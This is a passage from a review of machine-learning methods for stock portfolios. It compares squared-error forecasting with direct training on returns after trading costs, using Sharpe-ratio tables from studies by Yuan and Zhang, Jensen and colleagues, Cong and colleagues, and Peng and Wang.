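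Profits fell noticeably after 2000. Yuan and Zhang report that the squared-error portfolio's value-weighted returns were close to zero after 2004, while the directly trained portfolio's continued to grow. This is encouraging for direct training, because fading relations usually hurt both methods.

They tested two kinds of trading cost. One is a flat 0.5 per cent of the amount traded. The other depends on price impact: buying 10 per cent of a stock's monthly volume costs 1 per cent on average, for an investor with $1 billion on each side of the portfolio. The table gives Sharpe ratios after costs for the top and bottom tenths:

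| Training loss | Flat cost, equal weights | Flat cost, value weights | Price impact, equal weights | Price impact, value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.36 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Return with penalty, no costs | 3.54 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Return with penalty and flat cost | 3.58 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Return with penalty and price impact | not reported | not reported | 2.09 | 0.74 |

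The flat cost barely changes the ranking. Price impact eliminates nearly all the profit of the equal-weighted squared-error portfolio, because that portfolio invests heavily in stocks that hardly trade. A network trained with price impact in its loss avoids these stocks and reaches 2.09, or 1.95 with its own weights. But sorting stocks by the same network's output and value-weighting them gives 0.74, slightly less than training on squared error does.

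The cost-aware networks also had the previous year's characteristics as inputs, which helps them trade smoothly. The squared-error forecasts went into a decile sort that ignores liquidity, so this comparison mixes the effect of the loss function with the effect of a poor position rule.

### Forecasts, covariances and costs taken apart

*Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) combines squared-error forecasts with much better rules for choosing positions. Its test runs from 1981 to 2020 and excludes stocks below the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, which leaves about 1,200 at the end of 2020. The test assumes an investor who has $10 billion by that date and a risk aversion of 10, and who moves a stock's price by 0.1 per cent when trading 1 per cent of its daily volume.

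All the methods use the same 115 characteristics and similar models, which pass random combinations of the inputs through sine and cosine functions and fit a ridge regression to the results. The simplest method sorts stocks by forecast. Another multiplies the forecasts by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix and ignores costs. Two more also account for costs. One of these uses a single forecast for the next month, and the other uses separate forecasts for month 1, months 2 to 6 and months 7 to 12.

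Their direct method learns positions instead of forecasts. Theory says that an investor facing price impact should move gradually from the current holdings towards an ideal "aim" portfolio. In the case of a single stock,

$$\text{new holding} = m \times \text{old holding} + (1-m)\times\text{aim},$$

where $m$ is larger for stocks that are expensive to trade. If $m = 0.9$, the investor holds 2 per cent and the aim is 5 per cent, the new holding is 2.3 per cent. Jensen and colleagues make the aim a function of the characteristics and fit that function to the investor's utility after costs, with a ridge penalty. The problem has an exact solution.

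| Method | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, sorting | 1.10 | −11.87 | 2.60 |
| Forecasts and covariances | 2.00 | extremely low | 56.33 |
| Forecasts, covariances and costs, one horizon | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| Forecasts, covariances and costs, three horizons | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| Direct, with covariances and costs | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0.32 |

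Using covariance information raises the Sharpe ratio before costs from 1.10 to 2.00 without changing the training loss. So when a direct network beats a decile sort, it may be because the network uses information about risk that the sort ignores. An investor couldn't have earned the 2.00, though, because that portfolio trades 56 times its capital each month.

The method with three forecast horizons is the most similar to the direct method, since both use covariances and costs and plan ahead. The direct method's advantage over it is 0.22, which would be about two standard errors if their returns had a correlation of 0.8. This comparison is the best evidence here for direct training in stocks that a large investor could trade.

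Jensen and colleagues explain the result by how long signals last. A model that forecasts next month's return relies heavily on short-term reversals, which fade before a large investor can profit from them. Training a model directly on performance after trading costs favours slower signals, such as low valuations and high company quality. Forecasting returns at three horizons captures part of this information, but the researcher must then combine several models.

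The two cost-aware forecasting methods did this well only after extra tuning. Without it, their portfolios were much too large and left the investor worse off than holding cash. Jensen and colleagues used past utility to tune three settings that shrink the forecasts, increase the estimated risks and adjust the trading costs. This raised the three-horizon method's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.41 to 1.16. Tuning these settings on an economic criterion gained much more than the final step to full direct training.

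### Pricing factors with the highest Sharpe ratio

Economists who want to know why some stocks earn more than others have their own reason to look for the highest Sharpe ratio. Let $p$ be the excess return of a portfolio, and suppose that every stock satisfies

$$E[(1-p)\,r_i] = 0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad E[r_i] = E[p\,r_i].$$

A stock's average return then depends only on how its returns move with $p$, which is called a pricing factor. $1-p$ is a stochastic discount factor. The condition can hold for every stock only if no other portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio. If a stock had an average return $\alpha$ that the factor didn't explain, and residual volatility $\sigma_\varepsilon$, adding it to the portfolio would raise the squared Sharpe ratio by $(\alpha/\sigma_\varepsilon)^2$. If the factor's Sharpe ratio were 1, a stock with an alpha of 4 per cent and a residual volatility of 20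 per cent would raise it to 1.02.

A network can estimate the factor by minimising the average of $(1-p)^2$. If the positions have the best overall size, this average equals

$$\frac{1}{1+SR^2},$$

so minimising it maximises the Sharpe ratio. With a ratio of 0.5 per month, for example, the loss is 0.8. This is the earlier regression with a constant target, with a network in place of the linear rule. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the loss adds up over months and fixes the size of the positions, but it still penalises very large gains.

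Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, note that recent large networks of this kind have relatively few layers and don't forecast individual stocks' returns. A fair comparison with squared error would therefore have to use portfolios. The squared-error forecasts would also need a covariance matrix, because the $p^2$ in the pricing loss already contains information about how stocks move together.

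### Richer networks

AlphaPortfolio, Cong and colleagues' system, changes both the objective and the network. One part of the network reads each stock's last 12 months of data, and another compares the stocks with one another. The network then gives each stock a "winner score", and the system trades on the ranking. The reward in training is the Sharpe ratio over the following 12 months, which is very noisy because the period is so short. Cong and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the basic version, the trades don't affect the market, so the method is close to the direct training described earlier.

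From 1990 to 2016, AlphaPortfolio had a Sharpe ratio above 2. It stayed above 2 when Cong and colleagues removed the smallest 10 or 20 per cent of stocks, a milder restriction than the one Jensen and colleagues imposed. The ratio reached 4.7 in the early years and remained above 1.4 throughout the test.

Cong and colleagues also trained the network in two steps, forecasting first and building the portfolio afterwards, and report that direct training more than doubled the Sharpe ratio. The comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the two-step version looks like a weak baseline. If AlphaPortfolio's ratio was only slightly above 2, the two-step version's was about 1 or lower, less than the 1.35 that Cong and colleagues quote for the simpler networks of Gu and colleagues. The architecture also mattered, since the part of the network that compares stocks added about 0.4 to the ratio.

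A researcher whose network has hundreds of inputs is also more likely to use a figure from before its publication date by mistake. Zhu and Cai cite a case in which correcting such an error eliminated a celebrated profit from machine learning.

Peng and Wang kept squared error and changed only the network. They forecast US stock returns from 153 company characteristics and eight economic variables, with tests starting in 1987. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces the output of the previous one. In a residual network, a block of layers adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so extra layers can leave a good forecast almost unchanged. These are the Sharpe ratios of the value-weighted long-short portfolios:

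| Network | Few layers | Many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Residual | 1.92 | 2.07 |

The best and worst of these networks differ by 1.18 in Sharpe ratio, while changing the loss in Yuan and Zhang's experiment raised the value-weighted ratio by at most 0.20. The two studies use different data and test years, but the difference in scale is a reason not to credit the objective for a new system's gains when its architecture is also new. Nobody has yet trained Peng and Wang's residual network on portfolio returns after costs, which would show whether the gains from the architecture and the objective are additive.
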